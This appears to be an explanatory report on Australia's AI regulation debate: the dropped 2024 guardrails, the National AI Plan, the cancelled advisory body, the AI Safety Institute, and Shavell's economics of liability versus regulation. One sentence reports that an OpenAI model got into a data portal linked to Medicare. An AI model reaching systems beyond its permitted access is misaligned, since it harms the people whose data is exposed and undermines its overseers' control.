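# A general AI act or law made gap by gap: Australia's debate and other jurisdictions' choices

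## The question and the terms it uses

Countries can regulate artificial intelligence in two broad ways. A parliament can set duties for AI companies in advance, such as testing a model before releasing it, and apply them across the whole economy. Or it can rely on existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and medicines, and amend them when harms appear that they fail to cover. The European Union, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have passed AI laws, while the United States and the United Kingdom have no comprehensive one, as Bello y Villarino and Fraser point out in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety isn’t much more than a single dot point* (2026). Australia has leaned towards each of these approaches within two years.

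In September 2024 Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk and general-purpose AI. By early 2026 it had dropped both the guardrails and a planned body of expert advisers, and Fraser complains in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* (2026) that it gave little explanation for either decision. In July 2026 it changed course and announced mandatory national rules, the Australian Standards for AI, which it means to legislate early in 2027. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that in November, after an OpenAI model had got into a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, the government announced safety duties for the most advanced AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. It has not yet enacted these measures.

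### Models, developers and deployers

An AI model is the trained mathematical core of a product, and an AI system is the whole product built around it. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), for example, classes the ChatGPT app as a system and GPT-4, which the app ran on at the time, as a model. Much of the AI in everyday products is narrow, meaning that its makers built it for a defined task, such as recognising speech, and would have to redesign it for another. General-purpose AI is a model that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. Chatbots run on general-purpose models, and so do agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision.

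Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the category when more capable ones are released. Australia's November proposal covers "frontier AI companies", which the government defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). On that wording alone, whether the law covers a company could depend on what its rivals release.

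The developer is the company that builds a model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in a product or service. If a hospital buys a note-taking tool from a software firm and the tool runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer and the hospital is a deployer. The software firm may fit both definitions, because the department counts anyone who adapts or combines models as a developer and anyone who supplies a system to provide a service as a deployer. OpenAI is also a deployer when it runs ChatGPT. Lawmakers care about these labels because the people who can prevent a given harm work in different organisations. OpenAI chose the training data and can retrain the model, but only the hospital knows which patients the notes concern and whether a doctor reads them before acting.

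### Why general-purpose models fit poorly into sector law

Much Australian regulation is organised by sector. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, oversees AI in medical device software, and the financial regulators issue guidance on AI in banking and insurance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources kept this division in the National AI Plan, the government's December 2025 policy statement, under which each regulator finds and deals with AI harms in its own field.

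That works reasonably well for narrow AI. A program that looks for tumours in scans has one purpose, which its maker declares, and the TGA can judge the program against it. A general-purpose model has no single declared purpose. The same model may summarise a patient's file, rank job applicants and write a bank's software. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources observed in 2024 that these models can also do things their developers never intended, even when deployed for one particular use.

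Suppose a flaw from training makes a model treat people with certain surnames less favourably, and the flaw turns up at a hospital, a recruiter and a bank. Three regulators each see a deployer with a problem, but none is responsible for examining the model. The department calls risks that arise from how companies build and train models "upstream", and harms people suffer when somebody uses a system "downstream". Sector law deals mostly with downstream harms. Australia has upstream rules for gene and nuclear technology, but few for AI. The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, made a related complaint about the government's reliance on existing law. It said the industry minister had not explained how Australia would manage risks that cut across privacy, competition, employment and national security at once.

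The misfit is easy to overstate, because consumer, privacy and discrimination law apply across sectors and can cover both a hospital and a bank. Much of this law is also technology-neutral, meaning it regulates conduct or outcomes without naming a technology. The ban on misleading consumers covers a false statement from a shop's chatbot just as it covers one on a label. Treasury reviewed how consumer law applies to AI and found in October 2025 that Australians have the same protections for AI products as for traditional goods and services. The law therefore already applies to the shop, but for the most part nobody has the power to examine the model before the shop installs it.

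### Two choices: timing and scope

Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA), a digital rights group, objected that under the National AI Plan the country would now rely on "a patchwork of existing, predominantly post-fact laws". The phrase contains two complaints, one about how many laws there are ("patchwork") and one about when they apply ("post-fact"). A country could fix either problem without fixing the other, but much of the argument over AI law treats them as one, as if anyone who wants companies to act before harm occurs must also want a single AI act.

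An advance duty, or *ex ante* duty, is a legal duty that applies before any harm has happened, such as a duty to test a model before release. After-the-fact law, or *ex post* law, imposes liability or punishment once harm has happened. The distinction is not sharp, since a ban on misleading customers applies at all times and the prospect of a fine makes sensible companies careful beforehand. The practical difference is that an advance duty requires a company to do something specific, such as run a test, file a report or keep a record, and the company breaks the law by not doing it even if nobody is ever hurt. "Pre-market" is a narrower term than "ex ante", because a duty to keep monitoring a model after its release is also an advance duty, though the industry department treated the two terms as the same in 2024.

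Scope means the choice between a general AI act and gap-by-gap amendment. A general AI act is a single statute that puts AI-specific duties on companies across the economy. Gap-by-gap amendment means changing existing laws one at a time where they fail to cover a particular AI problem.

Cross the two choices and there are four combinations, all of them in use somewhere:

| | One statute across the economy | Separate laws, by sector or by case |
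|---|---|---|
| **Duties before harm** | A general AI act, such as the EU's AI Act | Medicines approval, where a company must satisfy the TGA before it sells a new medicine |
| **Consequences after harm** | Consumer law, under which a court can penalise a company that has misled its customers | Negligence, under which an injured person can sue whoever carelessly caused the injury |

Under medicines approval, a company may not sell a medicine until the regulator accepts its evidence that the medicine is safe, works and is manufactured properly. This duty applies even if nobody has fallen ill, and the law behind it covers only therapeutic goods. A negligence claim comes after an injury. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care and fell short of it, and that this failure caused the injury.

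Neither of the after-the-fact examples fits its box perfectly. Negligence covers every part of the economy, but it has no single statute behind it. Judges have built it up case by case, and each Australian state has modified it with its own legislation. Consumer law also allows for safety standards that some products must meet before they go on sale. Real bodies of law tend to fit more than one box in the grid, and a general AI act will normally also carry fines for companies that break it. Nobody yet knows much about how well the after-the-fact laws work on AI in practice. Bello y Villarino and Fraser found almost no test cases in Australia in negligence, consumer law or discrimination law.

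Still, the medicines example shows that prospective law does not require one big act. A much smaller example takes effect in Australia on 10 December 2026. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) explains that an organisation under the Privacy Act must from then on say in its privacy policy if it has arranged for a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect a person. The duty applies even if a human reviews the output. It is a piecemeal amendment to an existing privacy regime, but it applies whether or not any decision has gone wrong. Neely describes the trigger as "a computer program", so the duty does not depend on a definition of AI. He does see a drawback in building a regime this way, because each part looks narrow and none feels urgent, so a company's board can underestimate what they add up to.

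The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' 2024 paper also treated timing and scope as separate questions. All ten of its proposed guardrails were preventive, and it proposed three ways to put them into law: writing them into existing laws field by field, passing a framework act together with amendments to those laws, or passing an AI act for the whole economy. Under the first option, a government would have imposed preventive duties without passing an AI act.

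Another Australian proposal, the digital duty of care, does not fit any one column of the grid. It would require online services to assess and reduce foreseeable harm before it occurs. Henry, in *Australia set to ban ‘nudify’ apps*, describes it as placing legal responsibility on technology companies to take proactive steps. Fraser thinks its main advantage is that it could be general and flexible enough to reach many of the situations in which AI does harm. It would be much broader than a law written to fill a single gap, but it would not be a general AI act, because it would apply to online services whether or not they use AI and would presumably not cover a hospital's internal software.

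In this debate, "reactive" can describe either a law or the people who pass it. Incident-driven law is legislation that a parliament passes because a particular harm has become public. Such a law can still contain advance duties. Australia's November 2026 announcement responded to a breach, but its duties, such as letting outsiders evaluate a model, would also apply to companies that have never had a breach. Critics call a run of incident-driven laws "whack-a-mole", after the arcade game. Russ-Smith, Motsi-Omoijiade and Lazarus, in *Australia’s national plan says existing laws are enough to regulate AI*, use the comparison for technology companies that adapt while the legal system tries to catch up. The comparison fits a country better when its parliament responds narrowly, for example by banning one type of app, than when it imposes a duty to assess risks, which leaves less room for the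 next type.

### Statutes, delegated rules and industry codes

Counting laws is harder than the grid suggests, because legal duties come in layers. Statutes, the acts that a parliament passes, are the top layer. They are slow to change, since in Australia both houses have to agree to every amendment. Delegated rules are the layer below, and a minister or regulator makes them under a power granted by a statute. They are quicker to make and revise, but either house of Parliament can usually disallow them.

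Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies draft an industry code for their part of the internet. The eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, decides whether to register the code, which makes it enforceable. If a draft does not protect people well enough, the Commissioner can write a binding standard instead. Guidance, such as the six practices in the government's 2025 *Guidance for AI Adoption*, ranks lowest because it has no legal force.

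The layers blur the choice between one act and many. Parliament could pass a short AI act that sets out who owes duties and to which regulator, and leave the tests and thresholds to delegated rules. The regulator could then revise those rules one at a time as problems came up. There would be one statute, but companies subject to it would face many gap-by-gap amendments. Conversely, a parliament can put the same advance duty into five separate statutes.

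In Australia, a "standard" can be voluntary or binding. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 is not binding, while a standard that the eSafety Commissioner writes under the Online Safety Act is a delegated rule with penalties. The Australian Standards for AI are meant to be mandatory, but despite their name they are not a general AI act, at least as the government has described them so far. The consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), *Getting it right* (2026), covers requirements for large data centres and conditions for AI training, and treats the digital duty of care, privacy and consumer protection as separate work that the standards complement. Neely gives the proposed threshold for data centres as 30 megawatts and notes that the conditions on frontier training include incident reporting. Little of this would apply to an employer's purchase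 of a hiring tool.

### The Australian bodies involved

The Productivity Commission independently advises the government on economic policy but does not make rules. In August 2025 it recommended treating AI-specific regulation as a "last resort", as Barrett recounts in *Australia's AI policy vacuum* (2025). The eSafety Commissioner can order online services to take down certain harmful material and enforces the codes and standards under the Online Safety Act. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, usually called "the industry department", develops government policy on industry, science and technology, and wrote the 2024 guardrails proposal.

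The same department houses the Australian AI Safety Institute, which ministers announced in November 2025. Its job is to evaluate what new AI models can do, share what it learns and support action on the risks, according to the Minister for Industry and Innovation's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. It advises other regulators and has no enforcement powers. Its budget is A$29.9 million over four years, which Fraser considers far too little for the range of work the government expects.

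The government set up the Office of AI inside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) on 15 July 2026 to design the Australian Standards for AI and steer them into law, according to PM&C's *Office of AI*. The safety regulator that the Prime Minister announced in November does not exist yet. It would oversee risk assessments, outside evaluation of models, security controls and incident reports, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for introducing the bill when the plan came out.

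## Australia's 2024 proposals and why they were dropped

In January 2024, after a public consultation, Australia's government reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments from AI companies were not enough to prevent harm. It also promised to leave low-risk uses alone, such as planning parcel deliveries or managing traffic. In September, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a proposals paper that tried to address both points. The department defined which AI should count as high-risk, listed ten guardrails for it, and offered three ways to make them law.

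Ed Husic, then industry minister, launched the paper alongside the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which businesses could follow immediately. Husic (2024) wrote in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* that the voluntary standard would give businesses "certainty ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails". The public had four weeks to comment, until 4 October.

### Which AI counted as high-risk

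An AI system could be high-risk because of how an organisation used it. The organisation would have to consider five kinds of harm:

- harm to a person's human rights
- harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- legal effects on a person, defamation, or something similarly significant
- harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- harm to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law

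A company would then weigh how likely, severe and widespread the harm could be, and who would suffer it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed no score or cut-off, so the company would have to make this judgment itself. In the department's examples, a service that scans CVs and determines whether someone is suitable for a job is high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably isn't. A rostering system could be either, depending for instance on whether it ignores employees' caring duties.

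The EU and Canada had instead drawn up lists of high-risk uses. The department leaned towards principles because a list can catch harmless uses and may not keep up with the technology, though it asked the public whether a list would be clearer. A list probably would be clearer in borderline cases, such as a tool that sorts job applications but leaves the decision to a recruiter. Under the Australian principles, the employer would have to work out whether sorting amounts to determining suitability. The EU's list names systems that "analyse and filter job applications", so an employer there would start by presuming the tool is high-risk, although the EU exempts some preparatory tasks.

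The department proposed to class general-purpose models as high-risk on separate grounds. Nobody can foresee all the uses of such a model, and the department argued that by the time a harm became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent it. The guardrails would therefore apply to every general-purpose model, including any that could be adapted for a variety of purposes.

That is very broad, and on its face would cover a small, freely available model as well as the most powerful ones. The EU sets minimum duties for all general-purpose models and adds more for those that pose "systemic risk". The department seems to have known that its approach might be too broad, because it asked whether some models should have fewer duties. It also asked whether to set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, and suggested 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The government's November 2026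 proposal for frontier companies is much narrower.

### What the guardrails required

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources divided the duties between developers and deployers according to who could best control each risk. For example, a deployer that uses a model over the internet can't inspect its training data, so the duty to check that data fell on the developer.

| Guardrail | Developer | Deployer |
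|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible for what, how the company will comply, and how it trains staff | Publish who oversees the system once it is running |
| 2. Risk management | Find and reduce risks, including biases and security flaws in a general-purpose model | Follow the developer's instructions and manage the risks of its own use |
| 3. Data governance and security | Check the quality and origin of training and test data, and store it securely | Do the same for any data it adds |
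| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test the model before release and keep refining it afterwards | Monitor the system for new risks |
| 5. Human oversight | Build the system so that people can understand it and step in | Train those people to judge its output |
| 6. Informing people | Build in ways to label AI-generated content, where feasible | Tell people when AI makes decisions about them or is talking to them, and try to label AI content |
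| 7. Challenges | No separate duty | Set up a way for affected people to complain |
| 8. Sharing information | Explain the model's capabilities, limits and risks to deployers | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
| 9. Records | Document data, design, training and testing | Document how it uses the system |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show compliance before the system goes into use | Possibly repeat the assessment after retraining or a significant change |

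Some of these duties were stricter for general-purpose models. Guardrail 4 would have required their developers to do adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find dangerous capabilities. Guardrail 9 would have required anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities to tell the Australian government about the training run.

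How much the guardrails would have achieved depends a lot on the last one, conformity assessment. This checks whether a company has met its obligations, and a company that passes gets a certificate it can show the public. The department left open whether the developer, an outside firm or a government body would do the assessment. A developer that assesses itself has a reason to be lenient, but the department doubted that there were enough qualified outside assessors. It suggested that Australia might need one arrangement at first and another later.

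The department also left open how much record-keeping to require. It acknowledged that this could be a major burden for small and medium-sized businesses, and suggested letting them keep less detailed records, as the EU does.

### A hiring tool under the guardrails

An Australian retailer that receives thousands of applications for Christmas jobs might license a screening tool from a software firm. The tool would send each CV to a general-purpose model that an American lab runs, and the model would return a suitability score. Bias is a known danger of such tools. Amazon abandoned a hiring program that favoured men over women, a case the Department of Industry, Science and Resources cited in its paper.

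Before releasing the model, the lab would have to document its training data, test for dangerous capabilities, and look for biases that could matter in foreseeable uses such as hiring. After a conformity assessment, it could supply the model along with a summary of the model's limits. If the lab's tests had found that scores changed with an applicant's name, the software firm would learn this before building anything.

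The software firm would probably count as a developer too. It would have to test the tool specifically for hiring, for instance by submitting identical CVs under men's and women's names and comparing the scores.

The retailer, as the deployer, would tell applicants that AI was scoring them, train a recruiter to question the scores, and set up a way to complain. If the recruiter noticed that the tool marked down people who had taken time off to care for a parent, the retailer would have to tell the developer.

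A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination could challenge the result under guardrail 7, but she would still need discrimination law to get compensation. The department intended the guardrails to work alongside such laws. They would mainly help her with evidence. The department had identified difficulties of proof as a weakness of existing law, and an applicant can't prove that software discriminated against her if she doesn't know it scored her. Under the guardrails she would know, and the authorities could ask to see the test results.

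The department had not decided whether the retailer would become a developer if it retrained the model on its own past hiring decisions. In the EU, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name takes on the developer's duties. The department asked the public how far a deployer in Australia should be able to adapt a model before taking on those duties.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

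These companies' duties would also have depended on the legal route. Under the first option, government agencies would review the laws they were responsible for and add the guardrails where they were missing. The retailer would find its new duties in several amended laws, probably including privacy and discrimination law, and would answer to regulators it already knew. This is convenient for a business that works in a single sector. However, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources warned that agencies could define AI differently from one another, and that some might never add the guardrails.

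More seriously, the first option could impose duties before a product reached the market only where existing law already allowed for them, as medicines law does. No such law covers hiring software. The retailer might have had to explain its use of the tool, but the lab would probably have had no new duty to test the model unless Parliament passed further reforms.

The second option was a framework act. Parliament would put the definitions and guardrails in one statute, but they would have no force until other laws referred to them. The retailer would then find the same definition of high-risk AI in each law that applied to it, and existing regulators would enforce the rules with their existing penalties. Consistent wording would also make it harder for companies to exploit differences between laws. The guardrails might still not cover the lab, though, because they would apply only where the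 laws that adopted them applied.

The third option was an AI act for the whole economy. It would have bound AI labs, software firms and retailers directly, and either a new regulator or an existing one with extra powers would have enforced it. The department planned to let sector laws take precedence where they were at least as strict, so a maker of medical software already supervised by the medicines regulator might have noticed little change. The drawbacks were the risk of overlapping rules and the time and money a regulator would need.

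The department recommended none of the three options, although according to its own analysis only the AI act would reliably have covered the companies that build the models.

### The National AI Plan

The government passed no such law before the 2025 federal election. Husic's last day as minister was 12 May 2025, and he also left the front bench (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). Tim Ayres replaced him as industry minister. Businesses, particularly big technology companies, had raised concerns about the guardrails, and in August the Productivity Commission urged the government to pause them.

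The new ministers spent November revising their National AI Plan. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources under freedom of information law show that Ayres's office sent back edits on 6, 9 and 16 November. On 27 November, five days before publication, it was still waiting for final changes from the offices of the Prime Minister and the employment minister. The passages that the department released concern workers and unions and contain no reason for dropping the guardrails.

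The plan came out on 2 December 2025. Established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on harms. Regulators would report gaps in the law to the new AI Safety Institute, and the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

Observers disagreed about whether the guardrails had been abandoned or only delayed. The law firm MinterEllison told clients in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that there would be no standalone AI act and that Australia would not mandate the guardrails. Johnson reported that Ayres had put them on hold while the government decided their future. David Shoebridge of the Greens accused Labor of abandoning them under the guise of a delay. The Coalition, the main opposition at the time, said the absence of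 an AI act was the only good thing in the plan. The distinction made little difference to companies, which had no mandatory guardrails to comply with in either case.

The new minister and the commission's advice are the obvious possible reasons the government changed its mind, and the sequence of events fits both. Money probably mattered too. When Ayres launched the plan, he said that private investments already in progress could grow to more than A$100 billion. None of this proves a motive. Ministers argued that Australia already had strong, largely technology-neutral laws, and that relying on them used regulators' expertise and left room to respond as risks appeared. Ayres also rejected the description of this approach as light-touch.

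That case addresses only part of what the department had found fifteen months earlier. In September 2024 it had judged the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, partly because most existing duties fall on the organisations that use models. Treasury's finding that consumer law already covers AI products concerns harm to customers and doesn't show whether a lab tested its model. The plan offered an institute to monitor upstream risks but put no new duty on developers.

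The guardrails never became a bill. In March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) responded to a Senate committee's report on AI and listed its measures against AI harms. These included criminal offences for sharing sexual deepfakes, changes to privacy law, and a promised digital duty of care. It also mentioned a 2024 electoral bill that would have required labels on political material altered with AI. The government named no AI safety bill, and none of these measures put testing duties on developers of general-purpose models.

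### The advisory body that never met

The government also dropped its plan for permanent outside advice on AI, which had begun with a temporary group. In February 2024, *New artificial intelligence expert group* (Husic, 2024) announced its twelve members, most of them academics in law or computing. They included Toby Walsh, an AI researcher; Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property; and the chief scientist of the national science agency. The group was to advise on "options for mandatory guardrails", according to terms of reference quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024). It was to last until 30 June, and Husic said the government was considering a longer-term arrangement.

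The 2024–25 budget set aside A$21.6 million to "establish and reshape" the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI, and to create an AI advisory body (Startup Daily, *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan*, 2025). The body was to give independent advice from civil society, industry and academia. Later press reports attributed the full A$21.6 million to the advisory body, which overstates its budget.

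About 270 people applied, and the department chose twelve. It spent A$188,337 on advertising, recruitment, background checks and advice on the integrity of the process, according to documents released under a Senate order and described in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. In February 2025 Husic asked the twelve for the paperwork needed to appoint them. They then heard little for six months.

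*AI Body Scrapped After 15 Months of Preparation and $188K Spent* (Evans, 2026) reports that on 7 August an adviser to Ayres emailed the department to ask when it would tell the candidates about "the minister's decision". The department proposed to notify everyone who had applied. The minister's office agreed that the department should tell the twelve nominees, but not the roughly 260 other applicants, and said it could deal with any enquiries from them case by case.

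Fifteen months passed between the budget announcement and the cancellation. Officials had a shortlist of experts after about nine months, and the candidates spent the remaining six waiting on ministers. Press accounts that describe all fifteen months as spent finding experts are therefore a little unfair to the department.

The minister's office also prepared an explanation for nominees who asked why the body was not going ahead. Officials were to say that the government had considered the appointments "in light of the rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and that it was prudent to rethink how it obtained expert advice. If anyone pressed them on the delay, they were to point to a "rigorous and comprehensive process to identify candidates". They could add that insights from recruitment would be useful for future consultations.

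This explanation is weak because AI was also evolving rapidly when the government funded the body in May 2024, and a fast-moving technology is, if anything, a reason to have experts on hand. A simpler explanation is that the government was dropping the guardrails, and the body was supposed to build on the work of the group that had advised on them. Evans also treats the cancellation as part of the wider turn away from Husic's approach.

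The public learned of the decision in December, when the department answered a written question from Jane Hume, a Liberal senator. Critics of the decision had different reasons for wanting the body. Hawke (2025), the Coalition's industry spokesman, saw it as a forum for business and said in *Labor silences business and panders to unions on AI* that the decision left companies voiceless. By contrast, David Pocock, an independent senator, accused the government of repeating "industry lines" and urged ministers to listen more to independent researchers and civil society.

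### An outside committee and an in-house institute

The government's answer to these critics was the AI Safety Institute. A spokesperson told ABC News that the institute would advise on gaps in regulation "if and as they emerge", rather than relying "solely" on outside expertise. Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, said the institute would still be able to "tap into" experts overseas, in business and in unions. He also argued against concentrating responsibility for AI in one agency.

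The government has a strong case on technical testing. Twelve people with jobs elsewhere can read a developer's safety report and find its weak points, but they can't run a large programme of experiments on new models, which takes full-time staff and computing power. The Australian Government has promised the institute A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, once its initial funding runs out, so it should be able to keep its specialists. The institute can also run joint tests with similar institutes in other countries.

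The committee would have been more independent than the institute. Committee members would have earned their living elsewhere and could have criticised the minister in public, as Walsh did on national radio when he warned that Australia might repeat its mistakes with social media. The institute's staff work in the department that also promotes AI to business, and the plan gives outside experts no permanent seat, although it promises to consult them. The committee's independence would still have been limited, because a minister would have chosen its members and a minister was able to abolish it before it met.

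Publication is harder to compare. The Minister for Industry and Innovation promised that the institute would publish research for industry, academics and the public. But much of its work is advice to ministers and regulators, which the promise doesn't oblige it to release. If it warned a minister about a gap in the law and the minister did nothing, the public might never hear of it. A committee could have been in the same position if its terms required confidentiality, though its members would have been freer to resign and explain why.

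The government could have had both an institute and a committee. Its objection to relying "solely" on outsiders is a good argument for building an institute, but it doesn't rule out a committee, which could have told ministers when the institute was missing something.

Neither body could have forced a developer to do anything. In its announcement, the government promised to equip the institute to "ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", but under the plan the institute would only help existing regulators do so.

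## Acting before harm or after it: what theory says

When Australia dropped the guardrails in 2025, it left the companies that build AI models facing mostly laws that apply only after harm occurs. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) compared liability after an accident with safety rules set in advance, which he called regulation. He argued that whether the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make a company careful, or rules are needed, depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

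### What decides between liability and regulation

People who create a risk often know more about it than a regulator does, which is a reason to prefer liability. A man who cuts down a tree in his backyard knows better than any official how likely it is to hit the neighbour's garage, and having to pay for any damage gives him a reason to use that knowledge. An official would have to write one rule for all trees. However, in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell acknowledged that regulators sometimes know more. Judging a risk to health or the environment may take medical or ecological expertise that a small firm doesn't have.

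Ability to pay matters because a company can't lose more than it owns. A dam collapse can do far more damage than the dam's owner is worth, and past that point a bigger disaster costs the owner nothing extra. Economists call an injurer who can't pay for all the harm "judgment-proof". Insurance doesn't automatically solve the problem. *The judgment proof problem* (1986), also by Shavell, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If he bought full cover, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never otherwise have to bear, so he has good reason to buy less. Governments can address this by making insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers.

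An injurer can also escape liability because nobody sues. Someone with lung cancer may not know whether to blame her workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Other harms take many years to appear, or are spread across so many people that no single victim would find a lawsuit worthwhile.

Liability has an advantage in running costs because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, whereas inspections and paperwork cost money whether or not anybody is hurt. But lawsuits are expensive. In a 2005 survey of accident law, Shavell counted lawyers' fees, the litigants' time and the cost of running the courts as part of that expense.

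Shavell tentatively suggested that countries already follow this pattern. They leave falling trees and collisions at bus stops mainly to the courts, and regulate explosives, drugs and nuclear power. He conceded that interest groups influence the choice, so the pattern is only approximate.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how each system can go wrong. Suppose an AI developer's model has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm, say by disabling a payments network. A precaution costing $10 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. It would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year (1% of $5 billion), for a net gain to society of $40 million a year.

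If the developer has only a 10% chance of having to pay for the harm, the precaution saves it an average of $5 million a year. That is half what the precaution costs, so the developer skips it. The precaution would be worth buying only if the chance of paying were at least 20%. In theory, a court could make up for the cases in which the developer doesn't pay by multiplying damages by ten, but few companies could pay $50 billion.

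Limited assets can have the same effect. If the developer were certain to lose in court but owned only $800 million, the precaution would save it an average of $8 million a year, and the developer would still skip the precaution.

A regulator could order the $10 million precaution. But if it misjudges the technology, it might instead require one that costs $80 million and works no better. Society would then spend $80 million to prevent $50 million of harm, leaving it $30 million worse off than with no rule.

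On these figures, regulation beats having no rule as long as the regulator chooses correctly more than about 43% of the time, because a correct choice gains $40 million and a mistake loses $30 million. The result is very sensitive to the size of the risk, however. If the precaution cut the yearly chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would prevent only $5 million of harm on average, and even the cheap version would cost more than it saved. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the yearly chance of disaster from frontier AI.

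### Using liability and regulation together

Shavell's companion paper puts these ideas into a mathematical model. A firm spends x on care. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care is the one that gives the lowest total of spending and expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

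Here q is the chance that a victim sues, y is the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If q is less than 1, or the harm exceeds the assets, the firm counts only part of the harm and spends too little. More dangerous firms still spend more than safer ones, as long as the harm does not exceed their assets.

The regulator in the model knows how the risk varies across firms but not any individual firm's h. It therefore has to set one standard for all of them, and the best standard requires the care that suits the average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms too little.

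Shavell next considered firms that must meet the standard and also pay for any harm they do. The standard sets a minimum, and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous firms above it. The regulator can therefore set the standard lower than it would without liability, which spares the safer firms some needless expense.

His numerical example has firms that would each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident. With regulation alone, the best standard is $86.12 of care per firm. The results change as the threat of a lawsuit weakens:

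| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard if firms are also liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the last row, fear of a lawsuit would lead even the most dangerous firm to spend only about $80. No firm would go beyond the standard, so liability adds nothing to it. In the first two rows, using both liability and the standard is better than using either alone. Shavell concluded in the published version, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), that joint use is generally the best policy.

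This depends on victims still being able to sue a firm that has obeyed the rules, which Shavell describes as the general legal principle. If a parliament made compliance a complete defence, firms would have no reason to do more than the rules require, so the rules would have to be stricter.

The model assumes that a firm pays whenever it has caused harm and a victim sues. This makes liability look more effective than it would be in Australia, where a victim who sues for negligence must also prove that the firm was careless. Some firms that cause harm will therefore pay nothing even if they are taken to court.

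### How AI harms fit the model

Shavell's four considerations favour different rules for different AI harms. Liability works well when a shop's chatbot misstates the refund policy, because the shop knows its own policy and can afford the refund, and the customer knows who misled her. Making every shop test its chatbot in advance would cost a great deal and prevent little harm.

A job applicant who doesn't know that software scored her is unlikely to sue, even if the employer is clearly in the wrong and can afford to pay damages. The guardrails on informing people and keeping records would have made a lawsuit more likely, so duties that apply before harm can make the law that applies after it work better. In Shavell's model the chance of a lawsuit is fixed, so the two kinds of law may complement each other more than his results suggest.

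A company's ability to pay matters more in a catastrophe. The largest developers could pay billions in damages, but a small company that adapts and releases a model could not. Damages from the worst outcomes people worry about would exceed any company's assets. Victims might also have trouble working out whom to sue, since a lab, a software firm and a deployer may all have contributed.

It is harder to judge whether developers or regulators know more about the risks. A developer knows its training data and test results better than a regulator does, so a regulator that writes detailed technical rules will probably get some of them wrong. But each developer mostly sees its own models, so a body that tests models from many companies, such as the Australian AI Safety Institute, might find a shared weakness before any of those companies does.

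Shavell considered a similar case in an extension of his model, where the regulator knows one component of the harm that firms can only estimate. If firms underestimate it, they take even less care and the case for regulation grows stronger. If they overestimate it, they may already be careful enough, and the best regulatory standard can fall to zero. The case for regulating AI developers therefore depends heavily on whether they tend to underestimate the harm their products could cause.

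Sometimes nobody has discovered a danger yet. Better-informed regulators or stronger courts would help less with that problem than with the others.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Knowledge about a technology also changes over time, which Shavell's model leaves out. Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, argued that this creates a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, a government could change it fairly easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and control "has become costly and slow".

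Part of the difficulty is physical. In 1986 Australia began requiring new cars to run on unleaded petrol, but it didn't ban leaded petrol until 2002, because older cars still needed it. There is also a political difficulty, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, stresses that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct controls. AI data centres could create both difficulties, because they are expensive to alter once built and their investors and employees will have reasons to oppose rules that make the centres less profitable.

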